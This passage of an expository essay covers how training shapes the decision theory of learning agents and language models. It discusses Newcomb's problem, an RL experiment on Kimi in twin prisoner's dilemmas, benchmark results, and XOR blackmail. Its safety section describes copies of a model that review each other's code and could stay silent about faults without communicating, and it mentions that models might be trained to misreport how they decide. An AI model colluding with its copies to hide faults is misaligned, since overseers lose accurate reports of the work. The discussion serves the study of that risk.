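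These results depend on how the predictor works. If she forecasts each choice, and the learner can't randomize unpredictably, then one-boxing is regularly followed by the larger prize, and the learner takes one box. In both versions, the learner responds to what follows its acts, without a model of what causes what. It ends up choosing as CDT recommends when its acts vary while the forecast stays the same, and as EDT recommends when the forecast varies with the act.

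Demski similarly predicts that EDT and CDT agents that learn from experience will both learn to take one box if the predictor knows more about the agent's choice than the agent does. The CDT agent will learn this because no experiment could show it that its choice doesn't affect what is in the box. If the agent knows at least as much about its choice as the predictor does, both kinds of agent will learn to take two boxes.

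The result also depends on what the training compares. Suppose you make many slightly different copies of a program, let each one play repeatedly, and keep those with the highest averages. In Bell's game, a copy that takes one box 90% of the time averages 9.5, and a copy that does so 10% of the time averages 5.5. Training that compares whole programs therefore favours one-boxing, while training that compares the acts of one program favours two-boxing. When an engineer picks a training method, she makes, perhaps without noticing, the same choice between varying theories and varying acts that Greene's experimenter faced.

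The reward can also come from an overseer instead of the box. In Oesterheld (2019), the overseer scores each choice by the utility she expects from it, and the agent tries to get a high score. The agent's choice then depends on both its own decision theory and the overseer's. If the overseer follows EDT and gives her score before anyone opens the box, she will score one-boxing higher, so even a causal agent will take one box to get the higher score.

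### An experiment with copies

The theorem covers simple learners, and Bell and colleagues left the methods that developers commonly use on language models for later work. A 2026 paper, *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas*, tested one of these methods on Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The model played the game in which each player can give up 1 point to give the other 2. The prompts described its opponent as another instance of itself reading the same text. In one prompt, the players were market traders who could hold or slash their price.

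For each prompt, the researchers collected 16 answers from the model and scored each by how it would do, on average, against the other 15. They then reinforced answers that scored above the group's average and discouraged those below it. Suppose eight answers cooperate and eight defect:

Cooperating: (7 × 1 − 8 × 1) ÷ 15 = −0.07

Defecting: (8 × 2 + 7 × 0) ÷ 15 = 1.07

The average is 0.5, so the training encourages defection, as it does in any mixed group. Yet each of the 16 would have scored 1 if all had cooperated, and each scores 0 when all defect.

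Training also made Kimi 3.4 times as likely to name CDT as the correct decision theory. In 20 attempts before training, it never agreed that cooperating with a twin is irrational. Afterwards, it agreed 18 times. The researchers say they have shown only that this can happen. They used a simplified set-up so they could observe the effect with few resources, and they don't know how large it would be in the training companies actually use.

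Commenters disagreed about whether the training had gone wrong. One called it a catastrophic failure, because reinforcement learning is meant to raise the score, and here the score fell. Another replied that Bell's theory predicts this. Others thought that even an FDT agent should defect in this set-up. That makes sense if the agent's goal is to be reinforced, since when everyone cooperates, nobody scores above average, so nobody is reinforced more than when everyone defects. An agent whose goal was points would have done better by cooperating. So the slogan about winning can't guide the model's choice until its goal is specified as points or reinforcement.

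A designer who wants cooperation can reward each player with the two players' combined score. Cooperating then raises a player's reward by 1 whatever the other player does, so even a causal agent will cooperate. This is Schwarz's remedy again, with the concern for others built into the reward.

### What language models say and what they do

Language models mostly say they would take one box in Newcomb's problem. *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing* reported this of GPT-4o, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4. *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder* found the same in models from seven developers in early 2026, which also said they would smoke in the smoking lesion problem. FDT recommends both choices, though an evidentialist who accepts the tickle defence might too. Both studies were informal checks with a few prompts.

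In 2024, Oesterheld and co-authors published a larger set of questions, now known as DTBench. According to Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks benchmarks, it has 407 questions with correct answers, such as what EDT would recommend in a given case, and 130 about which choice the model itself favours. Guessing would get 40% of the first group right. In the 2024 study, models that understood the theories better also tended to side with EDT over CDT. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reported that by August 2026 Claude Fable 5 was answering 98% of the 407 questions correctly.

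The AI company Anthropic found the same pattern in its own models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which agreed with EDT more often when they had more computing time to think (*System Card*, 2026). But EDT and FDT give the same answer to most of the questions. Anthropic looked at 102 transcripts in which Mythos 5 worked out what FDT or a similar theory would recommend. In 90, it concluded that FDT and EDT gave the same answer, and it always chose that answer. In the other 12, it concluded that FDT gave CDT's answer rather than EDT's, and it chose FDT's answer 10 times.

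One of these 12 was a puzzle called XOR blackmail. A company might be facing a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A perfect predictor who knows whether there is a scandal sends the company a letter asking for $100 million, but only if exactly one of two things is true: there is a scandal, or the company will pay when it gets the letter. Once the letter has arrived, paying is proof that there is no scandal, so EDT recommends paying. But paying doesn't prevent scandals. If the chance of a scandal is 1%, the average losses are:

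A company that would pay: 0.99 × $100 million + 0.01 × $150 million = $100.5 million

A company that would refuse: 0.01 × $150 million = $1.5 million

Mythos 5 refused to pay. It also recognized the puzzle, named its source, a paper by Yudkowsky and Soares, and identified the expected answer. This makes the result hard to interpret, since a model trained on the literature can give FDT's answers without being disposed to act on them.

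Some of the questions are also poor measures of attitude. In an example from Cooper, who helped check the benchmark, an AI assistant notices that a program will learn to behave more as CDT recommends than as EDT does, and the question is whether it must warn the programmer. Claude Opus 4.7 answered no all four times. This is scored as favouring CDT, but a convinced evidentialist might also think that no warning was needed.

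Models that give much the same answer about Newcomb's boxes may still behave very differently in games. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, had 25 models play 38 standard games. GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 71.5% of the time, and the best predictor of a model's cooperation rate was which company had made it. But these differences needn't come from decision theory. A model may cooperate because it expects the other player to, or because its training has made it agreeable.

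The theory of reinforcement learning predicts a drift towards CDT, but the more capable models lean away from it on the benchmark, and nobody has yet reconciled the two. One commenter on the Kimi experiment suggested that either the pressure towards CDT is weak in practice, or companies are training models to misreport how they decide. Someone who helped develop the benchmark thought it more likely that companies weren't yet doing much of the relevant training. Testing how models act when real rewards depend on what their copies do would help settle this.

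### Does this matter for safety?

Anthropic tests its models' decision theory because it bears on how they will act toward copies of themselves. Suppose one copy of a model writes code for a company, a second copy checks the code, and the first checks the second's work. Reporting a fault earns a model 1 point and takes 2 from its copy. This is a twin prisoner's dilemma in which staying silent is cooperating. Models that follow CDT report each other. Models that follow EDT or FDT may both stay silent, without communicating, because each predicts that its copy will do the same. Both then score higher than if both had reported, but the company doesn't learn about the faults.

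In this case, the better the machines are at winning, the worse things go for their designer. *Reward hacking from a causal perspective* likewise argues that studying how training shapes a model's decision theory may help prevent collusion between agents that are supposed to check each other. One commenter on the Kimi experiment thought the pressure towards CDT might be one of the few properties of reinforcement learning that make people safer by default. Scott Garrabrant of MIRI thinks ideal reasoners would be updateless and identify with their algorithm, but in the conversation with Open Philanthropy he also allowed that people might prefer to build tools that lack both traits.

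The danger depends on the models' goals, however. A model whose goal is to get the code right will report faults under any of these theories. Being able to cooperate without communicating also has benefits. Anthropic notes that other agents may find it easier to cooperate with such models, and two fleets of cars that could reason this way might avoid a crash on the bridge.

One reason to doubt that the subject needs special attention is that companies will want their models to work well together anyway. A commenter on the Kimi experiment raised this point, and another answered that commercial pressure would lead only to son-of-CDT, which coordinates where the developer benefited from arranging it. The first replied that models have learned about decision theory from human writing, where the well-known reasons for cooperating with a copy come from EDT, FDT and UDT, so training them to cooperate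 would probably push them towards those theories as a whole. The Kimi result gives this reply some support, because training in games about things like market stalls was enough to change the model's answers to abstract questions about which theory is correct.
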